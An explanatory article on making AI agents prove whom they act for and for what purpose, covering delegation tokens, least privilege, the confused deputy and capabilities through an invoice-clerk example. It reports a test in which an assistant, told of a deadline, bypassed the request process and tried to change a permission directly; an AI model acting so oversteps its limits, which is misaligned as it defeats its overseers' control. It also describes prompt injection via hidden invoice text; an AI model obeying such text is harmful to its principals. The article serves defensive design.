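# Requiring AI agents to prove who they act for and why before they get tools and data

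## What does the rule ask an agent to prove?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions. Given a request in ordinary language, it may search a database, use the results to decide what to look up next, and finish by sending an email or making a payment. People commonly give an agent the access it needs by lending it their own password or a key that opens a whole system. The system it connects to then has no good way to tell which person wanted the work done, or why.

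Under the rule, an agent gets a tool or data only after proving which person or organisation it acts for and what purpose that party approved. The standards that let one web service act for a user on another already provide much of what is needed to prove who the agent acts for. How to prove the approved purpose is less settled.

### Agents, tools and credentials

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as a database search, an email sender or a payment service. To use one, the model writes a request as text, the scaffolding passes it to the tool, and the result comes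 back to the model as more text.

The important word for security is "discretionary", because an agent picks its next call while it is running, based partly on what it has just read. A script that fetches invoices does the same thing every night, and a reviewer can read its code before granting it any access.

Most useful tools require a credential, which is anything a caller presents to show who it is or what it may do. Passwords are credentials, and so are API keys, the long secret strings that services issue to other programs. An access token is a more specific kind of credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes it as representing "a delegated authorization decision", which means the token is evidence that someone entitled to decide has let the caller do certain things. (OAuth is the family of standards behind the web page where you choose whether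 to let an app see your calendar.) Tokens usually expire. In the standard's examples, one lasts a minute and another an hour.

A service that receives a credential must establish who the party is (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). A sign-in establishes only the first. With agents, knowing who signed in is even less help in deciding what to allow, because a different party is making the calls.

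Take Dana, an accounts clerk at a firm that holds 60,000 invoices. Dana may read 40,000 of them and approve payments up to £5,000. The firm also has an AI assistant, whose registration lets it read any invoice and draft emails but never pay anyone. One morning Dana asks the assistant why 12 invoices from the supplier Norvik are unpaid, and wants a reply drafted. All 12 fall within the 40,000 that Dana may read. Dana is the principal here, meaning the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and whose authority it uses. (Security documents often call any party with an identity a principal, the agent included. The narrower sense is the useful one for this subject.)

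The job requires one draft and 12 invoices, which are 0.03% of the invoices Dana can access and 0.02% of those the assistant can access. It involves no payment.

### What the invoice system can tell today

In August 2026, NIST published *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo that reviews how people currently give agents access. Many of the problems it describes have affected identity systems for decades, though Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that agents add new ones. Each practice leaves the service without a fact it needs, and Dana's request shows which one.

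In the first case, Dana types her password into the assistant. The invoice system receives a valid password and opens a session for Dana. It receives nothing that distinguishes her from software using her name. The assistant can now read 40,000 invoices and approve payments up to £5,000, even though the firm had decided that the assistant should never pay anyone. NIST says this damages accountability and non-repudiation, which is the ability to show afterwards that a particular party took an action and cannot credibly deny it. Finance and health care depend on non-repudiation. Password sharing is harder for consumer services to prevent because they do not control the agents their customers use. According to the post, it is likely to continue until the secure method is also the easy one.

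Alternatively, an administrator pastes a long-lived API key into the assistant's settings. The service can then verify that the caller has the key, but not who the caller is, because anyone with a copy can make the same calls. Long-lived bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, have the same weakness, though they can carry some limits. People leave both in configuration files, notes and logs, where anyone with access can copy them.

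The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker exploits an agent's access without exotic techniques. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity.

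A key can also expose data without being stolen. If it belongs to a service account with all the access the assistant is registered for, it opens all 60,000 invoices, including 20,000 that Dana is not allowed to read. If Dana asks the assistant about one of those, the invoice system accepts the service account's key and returns the information. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and somebody leads it to use that authority for the wrong party.

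NIST is right to list overly broad access as a separate fault, because switching to modern tokens does not fix it. A signed token that expires quickly may still cover every invoice. The service may then be able to identify the agent and whom it acts for, but not the task. If the task requires only twelve invoices, the service cannot distinguish a request for a thirteenth from the requests the task needs.

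Running the assistant on Dana's own computer under her user account combines several of these problems. The agent gets her files and permissions and acts under her name, and the firm loses any central list of which agents are running. The post's last item is excessive reliance on human approval, which trains people to click "allow" by reflex.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran online in January 2026. Asked what identity their agents usually act under, 52% named an application or workload identity, 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% an identity of the agent's own, and 31% a human user's identity, so many organisations evidently use more than one. Another 33% did not know how often they changed their agents' credentials, in addition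 to the 9% who rarely or never did.

These percentages are less believable than the general claim that borrowed identities are common. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Only 32% of respondents could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a human's. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), used the other 68% for its headline but dropped the word "very", so it counted everyone who gave a milder answer as unable to tell clearly. In the same survey, 69% agreed, at least somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator.

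### One sentence with five blanks

The rule would have every request for a tool or a piece of data fit one sentence:

**Agent A, acting for principal P, for purpose W, asks to do X to resource R.**

For Dana's task, one such sentence is "The invoice assistant, acting for Dana, for the purpose of finding out why 12 Norvik invoices are unpaid and drafting a reply, asks to read invoice 20417." The blanks are easy to fill in, so the proof depends on where each entry comes from and who checks it.

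| Part | In Dana's case | Who supplies it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the agent | The invoice assistant | The firm, which registers the assistant and issues it a key of its own | The enforcement point, against the firm's register of agents |
| P, the principal | Dana | Dana, by signing in | The service that issues the token, then the enforcement point |
| W, the purpose | Explain 12 unpaid Norvik invoices and draft a reply | Dana, by approving a recorded purpose statement | The enforcement point, which confirms that the approval exists and is still in force |
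| X, the action | Read, or create a draft | The agent, at each call | The enforcement point, against the permissions for this task |
| R, the resource | Invoice 20417, or the one draft | The agent, using the firm's own invoice numbers | The enforcement point, against the permissions for this task |

The enforcement point is the component that allows or refuses each tool call. It must be outside the AI model because the model can be manipulated. The task grant, which is the set of permissions for this task, covers only 12 invoices and one draft, even if Dana or the assistant may have access to more on other days.

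A, P and W stay the same for the whole task, while X and R change from call to call. To be useful, the agent has to be free to propose X and R, but A, P and W must come from another source. If the assistant could fill in P by writing "on behalf of the finance director", anyone could fill it in, including whoever wrote the last document the assistant read.

For A, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, keeping a trusted register, and denying access to any agent or key not on it. There is no settled practice for what such an identity should contain, and NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) leaves open whether it should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

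P and W are harder to establish than they appear, because people ask for outcomes rather than specific actions. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update essay by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, follows a fictional employee, Emily, who asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. Her sign-in establishes who is asking and her request shows what she wants, but neither determines what the agent may do for her. In Vuppala's design, the workflow first matches her session to her account, then looks for the dashboard in a catalogue of things she is allowed to know about and asks her to choose if two of them fit. It then shows her exactly what the agent will submit. Her confirmation creates a record of the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, and the record expires if nobody uses it.

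Dana's request would work the same way. "Norvik's unpaid invoices" would become a list of 12 invoice numbers, and Dana would confirm that list and the single draft. The firm decides what she can delegate. It might let clerks delegate permission to read but never to approve payments, and Dana could not override that by confirming a request.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes a closely related proposal that third parties should be able to verify that a caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human and that it has the permissions it needs. The rule adds a separate check of W.

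### Acting for Dana and acting as Dana

The difference between delegation and impersonation is easiest to see in what the invoice system writes down. If the assistant uses Dana's credentials, the log gets a line like this:

`09:14:07  user=dana  action=read  invoice=20417  result=allowed`

If the assistant uses its own credentials together with proof that it works for Dana, the line has one more field:

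`09:14:07  user=dana  actor=invoice-assistant  action=read  invoice=20417  result=allowed`

The first is impersonation, which Jones and colleagues define as one party getting another's rights within a defined context and being indistinguishable from that other party there. The invoice system therefore cannot tell the agent from Dana. The second is delegation, in which the agent keeps a separate identity and everyone involved understands that it represents Dana. The standard expresses this with a token whose main subject is the user and whose "act" field, short for actor, names the party doing the work. For agents, a delegation token is a signed, short-lived data object of this kind that names the agent, the principal and the limits of the delegated authority.

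The extra field helps when something goes wrong. Suppose the log shows 3,000 invoice reads in four minutes. Without the field, the firm can tell only that Dana's account made the reads, and the obvious way to stop them is to lock Dana out. With it, the firm can trace the reads to the assistant and switch it off while Dana keeps working. Dana also doesn't have to explain reads she never made.

Under the standard, both impersonation and delegation tokens can grant broad or narrow access. An impersonation token can be limited in scope or time, or to a single use, so the firm could issue one that opens only the 12 Norvik invoices, but the log would still name only Dana. A delegation token could correctly name the assistant and still let it do everything Dana can, including making payments. The firm therefore has to address who acted and how much they could do separately.

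Both log lines also lack a reason. Jones and colleagues define token fields for the current actor, a party allowed to become the actor, the client program and the scope of access, but none for a reason. A firm that wants one has to add it, for example as a task number that links to the purpose statement Dana approved.

### What a signature can settle

Most of the proof in this scheme relies on digital signatures. The signer computes a signature from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. Signatures work well for A and P because the assistant can sign its requests with its own key, and the firm's sign-in service can sign a statement that Dana logged in at 09:10.

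The firm can also keep a signed record of Dana's approval, which gives the time (09:12), the wording of the task, and the 12 invoices and one draft it covers. As Vuppala points out in Biometric Update, an approval means nothing if the agent can press the approve button itself. For riskier requests, he wants a step that the agent cannot perform, such as a fingerprint check or a tap on a passkey (a login key held on the user's device).

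A signature cannot prove why an agent makes a request. Suppose one of the Norvik invoices contains a line of hidden text telling any AI system that reads it to collect the supplier's bank details as well. If the assistant mistakes that line for an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection, its next request may come with the same key, token and task number as the one before, and with a plausible explanation. The assistant could sign the explanation, but the signature would prove only that the assistant had produced it.

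An agent can also attempt an unauthorized change without a hostile motive. Vuppala's team was testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had told it to. Vuppala concludes that the service should refuse such a call whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it. The purpose in the rule therefore has to be the one Dana approved, which a signed record can establish, because nobody can sign for the assistant's reason for making a particular call.

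## How does the rule relate to least privilege and earlier models of delegation?

The rule combines ideas that are much older than AI agents. By the mid-1970s, people designing shared computers had concluded that a system must identify the source of every request and that a program should have no more authority than its job needs. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s then studied programs that act for someone else. They could usually read a program's steps in advance, which nobody can do with Dana's assistant.

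### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave eight principles for designing shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the harm from an accident or error, and it shortens an investigation because fewer programs could have caused the problem. If someone at Dana's firm approves a fraudulent payment, investigators can rule out the assistant as long as it never had her password.

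Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from. A and P in the rule's sentence are meant to identify that source. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to be wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Suppose the invoice system checks Dana's rights at 09:12 and she moves to another team at 09:30. If the system relies on the remembered result, the assistant can keep reading invoices that Dana can no longer open.

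A firm can follow either principle without the other. It could check every call the assistant makes against a policy that allows access to all 40,000 invoices, or limit the policy to 12 invoices and check only the first call.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access to depend on explicit permission, so that anything nobody has considered stays off limits. They called this fail-safe defaults. The assistant can't read a thirteenth Norvik invoice because the task grant doesn't list it. If Dana leaves out an invoice by mistake, the assistant's request fails and she finds out. If the firm instead lists what the assistant must not read, the assistant can read anything the firm forgets to list, and quite possibly nobody notices.

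The paper also describes the "prescript", a forerunner of W, the purpose. A prescript is a rule someone must follow before gaining access, and it gives a person the chance to judge whether the need is real. The examples mostly concern changes to access rights. The system might log who made the change, delay it for a day, or wait until a second person attempts the same change. Saltzer and Schroeder thought prescripts were essential for modelling how authority works in real organisations, but found them poorly developed in the systems of their time. Purpose-based access control, which makes the reason part of the access decision, came later.

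### Hardy's compiler and the billing file

A program that works for two parties at once causes problems that neither principle fully addresses. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about such a program at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX.
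2. Engineers wanted to know which language features people used. They gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, so that it could update a statistics file there called STAT.
3. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.
4. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's licence for SYSX and opened it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

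The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers granted the licence. Hardy considered having the compiler reject file names in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. Blocking BILL by name would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The general rules for opening a file were also becoming too complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, he needed 14 "and"s and "or"s.

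Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence, with no way to indicate which one a particular write relied on. Engineers added a system call for choosing between them, which he describes as switching hats. The compiler could then try to open BILL on the user's authority, and the operating system would refuse. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the call worked only for files.

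Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for BILL could not give the compiler one, even if they knew the file's name.

Whenever Dana's assistant uses a service account's key, it is in the same position as the compiler, because it gets its instructions from Dana but its access to 60,000 invoices from the firm.

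### What "speaks for" means

In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) developed a logic for stating whose authority a request uses, and built a working system on it. The logic's central relation is "speaks for". A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, a service may believe that B says it too. Making a request counts as saying something. For example, the line from a terminal speaks for the person logged in there, because people can reach a computer only through a channel of this kind.

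Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), write "A speaks for B" as A ⇒ B, meaning that A is at least as powerful as B. If everything the assistant says counts as Dana's word, the assistant can do whatever Dana can, and it may also have rights of its own. It is therefore at least as powerful as she is, even though a spokesman is usually the lesser party. Dana, or anyone who already speaks for her, can create this relation by declaring it. The assistant cannot create it by declaring that it speaks for her.

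Once the invoice system accepts that the assistant speaks for Dana, it must treat the assistant's request to approve a £4,000 payment as Dana's request. Lending the assistant her password has the same effect.

"Assistant for Dana" names a compound party, the assistant acting on Dana's behalf, and both sides have to consent to it. In the 1992 scheme, Dana first states that the assistant, when quoting her, speaks for "assistant for Dana". The assistant accepts by making the same statement while quoting her. It then has to present each request it makes for her as a quotation, such as "Dana says: read invoice 20417." Lampson and colleagues require the quotation so that the assistant cannot use the delegation by mistake when it makes requests on its own behalf, a safeguard Hardy's compiler lacked.

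A valid request by "assistant for Dana" shows the invoice system that Dana delegated to the assistant and that the assistant presents this request as hers. It does not show that Dana asked for invoice 20417. A quotation without a delegation proves less, because the party quoting "could be mistaken or lying" (Lampson and colleagues). Abadi and colleagues therefore distinguish "assistant quoting Dana", which needs no evidence that she delegated anything, from "assistant for Dana", which requires certificates.

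The compound name also matters for an access list, which names the parties that may use an object. A list that names only Dana admits anything that speaks for Dana, but not "assistant for Dana", so the firm can give the pair fewer rights than she has alone, though the logic does not determine how many fewer. Both papers offer roles as one way to limit the pair's rights. Dana might delegate as "Dana as invoice reader", much as a system manager can spend most of the day in an ordinary user's role to guard against mistakes. Lampson and colleagues also mention weaker versions of "speaks for" that cover only reading or only one file, and suggest that a delegation should expire after perhaps 30 minutes unless the delegator renews it.

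### Lists, roles, attributes and capabilities

The firm still has to record the assistant's rights in some form. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes two common models besides access lists and capabilities. Role-based control assigns permissions to roles, such as accounts clerk. Attribute-based control evaluates facts about the caller, the object, the action and the circumstances. The table applies the simplest form of each model to Dana's request.

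| Model | What the firm would record | What the assistant could read | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access list | "Assistant for Dana: read" on each of the 12 invoices | Those 12 | The firm must add 12 entries and later remove them |
| Roles | The assistant has the role "invoice reader" | All 60,000 | Roles describe standing jobs, and this task lasts a morning |
| Attributes | Allow reading if the supplier is Norvik, the invoice is unpaid and Dana's task is open | Whatever matches at the time | A Norvik invoice that arrives at noon matches too |
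| Capabilities | 12 read-only references, which the firm issues to the assistant | Those 12 | A reference need not show who the principal is |

Of the earlier models, roles fit the rule worst. Giving the assistant Dana's role would let it open 40,000 invoices and approve payments. The firm could create a new role for each task, but it would soon have thousands of roles, each used for one request.

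Access under an attribute rule changes as the facts change, which may or may not be what Dana wants. If the firm pays one of the 12 invoices halfway through the task, the assistant loses access to that invoice under the rule in the table, perhaps before finishing the explanation. Dana approved a list of invoice numbers, so an attribute rule would have to include those numbers to match her approval exactly.

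In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) base access checks on relationships instead. A check follows recorded links, for instance from the assistant to Dana, from Dana to her team, and from the team to its invoices. They chose this model partly because it can also express roles and many attribute rules. Their design adds checks on delegation and scope on top of the firm's existing access rules, so the firm does not have to rewrite those rules for agents.

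### Calculating the overlap

When a firm stacks checks in this way, the assistant may do something only if every check permits it. For the rule, that gives the following formula:

**effective authority = principal's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task grant**

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of all three sets. The agent's ceiling is the most the firm ever lets this agent do, whoever it works for. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a task grant as part of the user's authority, delegated under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy.

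| Action | Dana's rights | Assistant's ceiling | Task grant | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | 40,000 | 60,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Draft a reply | Her own drafts | Any draft | One draft | One draft |
| Approve payments | Up to £5,000 | None | None | None |

Dana's rights and the assistant's ceiling both allow reading 40,000 of the invoices, and the task grant narrows that to 12. The ceiling allows no payments, so the assistant can't make any even if a careless task grant includes them. If the grant mistakenly listed a thirteenth invoice from the 20,000 that Dana can't read, her rights would still limit the assistant to the original 12.

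The sets have to contain pairs of an action and an object, such as "read invoice 20417". Suppose the firm instead stores the two actions (read and write) in one list and the 13 objects (12 invoices and a draft) in another, and allows any combination. That makes 26 permissions when Dana approved 13, and the extra ones include permission to write to all 12 invoices.

Without the task grant, the assistant still proves that it is the firm's registered assistant and that it acts for Dana, and the log names both parties. But it can read 40,000 invoices, more than 3,300 times as many as the job requires. If hidden text in one invoice misleads the assistant, it could reach everything Dana can read. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues call authentication necessary but insufficient.

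Adding a purpose does not guarantee a small grant either. Dana could approve "help me with supplier accounts", and a grant that fits those words might cover all 40,000 invoices while still satisfying the rule. The rule supports least privilege by supplying a principal and a purpose, but the firm still has to turn the approved purpose into the smallest set of permissions that will do the job.

The smallest set of permissions an agent needs may be unknown when it starts a task. For example, the 12 invoices may be unpaid because they do not match the purchase orders, which the assistant can discover only by reading some of those orders. Zhou and Zhang point out that different plans for the same goal can need different permissions. An assistant that processes records locally needs fewer permissions than one that sends them to an outside service, because sending them discloses them to another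 party.

The firm could start the assistant with the 12 invoices and ask Dana to approve access to the purchase orders when it needs them. But Bucci, Caballero and colleagues warn that people who tire of such questions eventually grant broad permissions to stop them (*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation). In Dana's case, it may be better to include the matching purchase orders from the start, even if the assistant turns out not to need them.

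### Where the overlap is the wrong answer

Hardy's compiler is a good test of the formula. The user had no right to write to BILL, so the overlap would have protected the billing records. But the user had no right to write to STAT either, so the overlap would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, which it legitimately needed to do.

Dana's firm could easily have such a case. Suppose one Norvik invoice is on hold because another department already entered it, and that department's copy is among the 20,000 invoices Dana cannot read. If the assistant searches for duplicates only in the 40,000 she can read, it will wrongly tell her there are none. A useful duplicate check has to search all 60,000 invoices and return only "duplicate" or "no duplicate".

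Saltzer and Schroeder described a protected subsystem, in which only the subsystem's own programs can access the data directly and everyone else must go through a few fixed operations. For example, it could give out the average of a set of salaries without revealing any individual salary. Lampson and colleagues mention a database system that opens the files storing the database by combining its own authority with a user's delegation.

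The firm can handle this by splitting the work into two requests. In the first, the assistant, acting for Dana, asks for a duplicate check on invoice 20417. The overlap permits this request if Dana may order such checks and both the ceiling and the task grant include them. In the second, the checking service searches the invoices under its own identity, with the firm as its principal. The firm should not give the assistant both sets of rights. The assistant could then read 60,000 invoices and approve payments up to £5,000, and it would have the same problem as Hardy's compiler. Even with the split, Dana learns something about a record she cannot open if the result is "duplicate". Saltzer and Schroeder raised a similar concern about people using statistical queries to infer data they cannot see directly.

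Joint approval is another exception. Suppose a £9,000 payment needs approval from two clerks. The overlap of their individual rights does not include the payment, because neither clerk may approve it alone, but together they may make it. Abadi and colleagues treat co-signers as a compound party, "A and B", which a service can trust with a request even if it trusts neither member alone. The firm would have to treat the pair as the principal before applying the formula.

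### Is holding the right reference enough?

Advocates of capabilities think starting with identity is a mistake. Bucci and colleagues would replace the question "Who are you?" with "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?"

Their case builds on Hardy's. When a service checks identity, the caller names an object and the service looks for any right the caller has over it. Whoever supplies the name can therefore cause someone else's right to be used. With an agent, the name might come from a supplier's email. If the agent can reach an invoice only through a reference, and nobody has given it a reference to invoice 31000, an instruction in an email to open that invoice has no effect.

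This is a strong objection to checking identity alone, but the full rule largely meets it. Suppose Dana has also asked the assistant to review a confidential dispute with another supplier. A and P are the same for both tasks. If only identity is checked, a misleading line in a Norvik invoice could lead the assistant to open the dispute file, because it is allowed to read that file for Dana. If every call must also cite one task, the enforcement point can compare the call with that task's grant and refuse it. The task number works like Hardy's switch between hats, with a separate hat for every task. The scaffolding has to attach the number, though, because a misled assistant could cite the wrong task.

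Granting access to whoever holds a reference also creates practical problems for the firm. Saltzer and Schroeder described three in simple capability systems. If Doe lets Smith read a file and then regrets it, Doe cannot disable Smith's copy of the capability and may have to destroy the file. Smith can pass copies to others without Doe's knowledge. Finding out who can reach the file would require searching the whole system for copies. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted "some loss of accountability", because a program running on capabilities no longer needs to carry the name of the person it runs for. If the firm logged only valid references, without names, it could not trace a burst of invoice reads to Dana's task or to the assistant.

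Capability designers have worked on these problems. Saltzer and Schroeder report a proposal by Redell in which the owner shares a file through a separate intermediate object for each recipient. Destroying one object cuts off only its recipient and anyone using copies of that recipient's capability. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this solved revocation but helped only slightly with copying and review.

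Bucci and colleagues include accountability in their definition of delegation. If Alice delegates to Bob, she must be able to revoke his access separately, and the system must be able to attribute his use of it to him. So they also want a record of who is responsible, but they object to using identity to decide access.

They also question how much the agent's own identity matters. They suggest that someone whose car is hit from behind has little interest in the other car's serial number. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, and responsibility lies with whoever gave it the task or supplied the agent, the model or the tools. That is a fair reason to care more about P than A after an incident, but during one the firm still needs A so it can stop the right assistant.

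### Combining the two designs

Saltzer and Schroeder described a system that combines access lists with capabilities. It checks an access list when a program first uses an object, then loads a capability that makes later accesses fast. Its weakness is that removing someone from the list does not cancel capabilities already in use unless the system clears those too.

Dana's firm could work the same way. At 09:12 it would check her sign-in, the assistant's registration and the approved purpose, calculate the overlap, and issue 13 references, one for each invoice and one for the draft. Its records would link each reference to Dana, the assistant and the task. If Dana lost her access at 09:30, references that last 30 minutes would still work until 09:42 unless the enforcement point cancelled them sooner.

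The AI model should never receive the references in a form that works elsewhere. Bucci and colleagues do not trust agents built on language models to keep secrets. A University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, shows how to avoid a similar problem with Hardy's compiler on a Unix-like system. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, which refers to it by a number such as 3. Guessing another number does not open another file. Similarly, the scaffolding could present Dana's invoices to the model as numbers 1 to 12 and keep the real references out of the model's text.

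Hardy wrote that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms suffered more from the combined drawbacks than they gained from the combined strengths. The firm would have that problem if its invoice system accepted references but still let any caller with a valid login look up any invoice by number. A misled assistant could then ask for invoice 31000 by number, so limiting it to 12 references would achieve nothing.

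## How can an agent prove who it acts for?

When the invoice assistant asks for the first Norvik invoice, the invoice service has to establish that the caller is the firm's assistant and that it is working for Dana. A single signed token can carry both facts. Before signing the token, a token service has to check that the assistant has its own identity and that Dana has signed in and approved the assistant.

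### An identity for the running software

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent as a workload, which is the engineering term for a running piece of software. The agent repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until some condition ends the task. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and it mostly explains how to combine existing standards. One of the draft's editors defended this approach at a meeting on 3 June, according to the minutes, *WIMSE Interim* (Stride and Richer, 2026). He argued that AI is software, so nobody has to start from scratch, and that designers have to solve identity before they can reason about authorisation.

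The draft gives each agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of that identity. The identifier can follow SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used set of specifications for identifying workloads. Dana's assistant might have the identifier `spiffe://firm.example/invoice-assistant`. `firm.example` is the trust domain, roughly the set of systems under the firm's control, and `invoice-assistant` identifies one workload within it.

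Anyone can copy an identifier, so the assistant also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a secret key. Having an administrator paste one into the settings would bring back the long-lived keys the firm is trying to get rid of. With SPIFFE, a provisioning component collects evidence about the program when it starts, such as information from the hosting platform about what is running and where. If the evidence fits the firm's policy, the component issues a short-lived credential and replaces it before it expires.

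This identity is only as reliable as the evidence for it. If the policy checks only that a program is running on a particular server, any program on that server can get the assistant's credential. Measuring the software itself would reveal a substituted program, but the firm would have to update its policy with every release.

Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to any credentials, so the scaffolding around the model holds the key and signs the requests.

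### Dana signs in

OpenID Connect extends OAuth to handle sign-in. Dana's browser goes to the firm's sign-in service, where she uses her passkey, and returns to the assistant with a one-time code. The assistant exchanges the code for an ID token, a signed statement of who signed in. The assistant never handles her passkey or password.

The assistant doesn't send this ID token straight to the invoice service, though that would be simpler, because the token is addressed to the application Dana signed in to. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) points out that only that application and the issuer are supposed to process it. If the invoice service accepted ID tokens addressed to other applications, the app Dana uses to order lunch could read invoices with the ID token it received when she signed in.

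Signing in doesn't delegate anything either. OAuth applications usually ask for approval on a separate page after sign-in. At Dana's firm, she delegates through the approval she gives at 09:12.

Kasselman and colleagues count a user's confirmation as authorisation only once the authorisation server (the service that issues access tokens) has turned it into a grant that others can verify, so clicking a button in the assistant's own window is not enough. The server could, for instance, send a notification to Dana's phone and wait for her to approve the request in a separate app. The existing protocol for this assumes that the client starts the process, and the draft's editors admit that it doesn't fit well when an agent needs a confirmation halfway through a task.

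### Exchanging two proofs for one token

The assistant now has proof of its own identity and proof that Dana signed in. It sends both to the firm's authorisation server, using the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, also known as RFC 8693. Leaving out some technical parameters, the request contains:

```
subject_token = Dana's ID token
actor_token   = the assistant's SPIFFE credential
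resource      = https://invoices.firm.example
scope         = invoices.read
```

The server verifies both proofs, looks up Dana's approval and issues a delegation token.

Looking up the approval is essential because both proofs can be genuine but unrelated. Suppose the firm's marketing bot, which has a valid SPIFFE identity, gets hold of Dana's ID token. It could submit the two together and ask for a token that names the bot as her agent. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could pair a valid user token with an unrelated actor's token in this way and get a grant that overstates the actor's authority.

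The `resource` line comes from another standard, RFC 8707, which lets a client name the service where it plans to use a token. Dana's reply to Norvik will be a draft in the mail system, so the assistant has to make a second exchange to get a token for that system. This is more work for the software, but an attacker who breaks into the mail system and collects the tokens arriving there can't use them to open invoices.

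### The token for Dana's task

The first exchange might produce this token:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/invoice-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://invoices.firm.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "iat": 1770023520,
  "exp": 1770025320,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Vx3kR8...t9Qw" }
}
```

The authorisation server adds a short header and signs the whole thing.

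| Field | Name | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer | The firm's authorisation server, whose public key the invoice service uses to check the signature |
| `sub` | Subject | Dana, the principal. A real system would use an account number, because two people can share a name |
| `act` | Current actor | The invoice assistant, under its SPIFFE identifier |
| `aud` | Audience | The invoice service, the only place that should accept this token |
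| `scope` | Scope | Permission to read invoices |
| `iat`, `exp` | Issue and expiry times | 09:12 and 09:42 on 2 February 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `cnf` | Key binding | A fingerprint of the assistant's public key, shortened here |

`sub` supplies P in the rule's sentence, and `act` supplies A. The `invoices.read` scope is much too broad for the task, since it covers all 40,000 invoices that Dana may read. OAuth also has a format for detailed permission requests, which could list the 12 invoice numbers.

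Proposals differ on where to put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, the field for the program that requested the token. This works when every agent has its own registration. If the firm runs its invoice, travel and hiring assistants on one platform with one registration, all three have the same `client_id`, and no one can tell from the log which of them read an invoice. Parecki and colleagues say the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. Two of them, Parecki and Campbell, also worked on the Kasselman draft, so the difference probably reflects unfinished details more than a dispute.

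The last field protects against token theft. Under the DPoP standard (RFC 9449), the assistant attaches a new signed proof to each request, covering the request's type and destination address. The invoice service checks that the key behind the proof matches the fingerprint in the token. A thief who copied the token from a log can't make the next proof without that key.

An attacker who takes over the assistant can still make proofs, because the assistant's own software will sign them. Keeping the signing key in a security chip prevents the attacker from taking it elsewhere, but they can still use it as long as they control the assistant.

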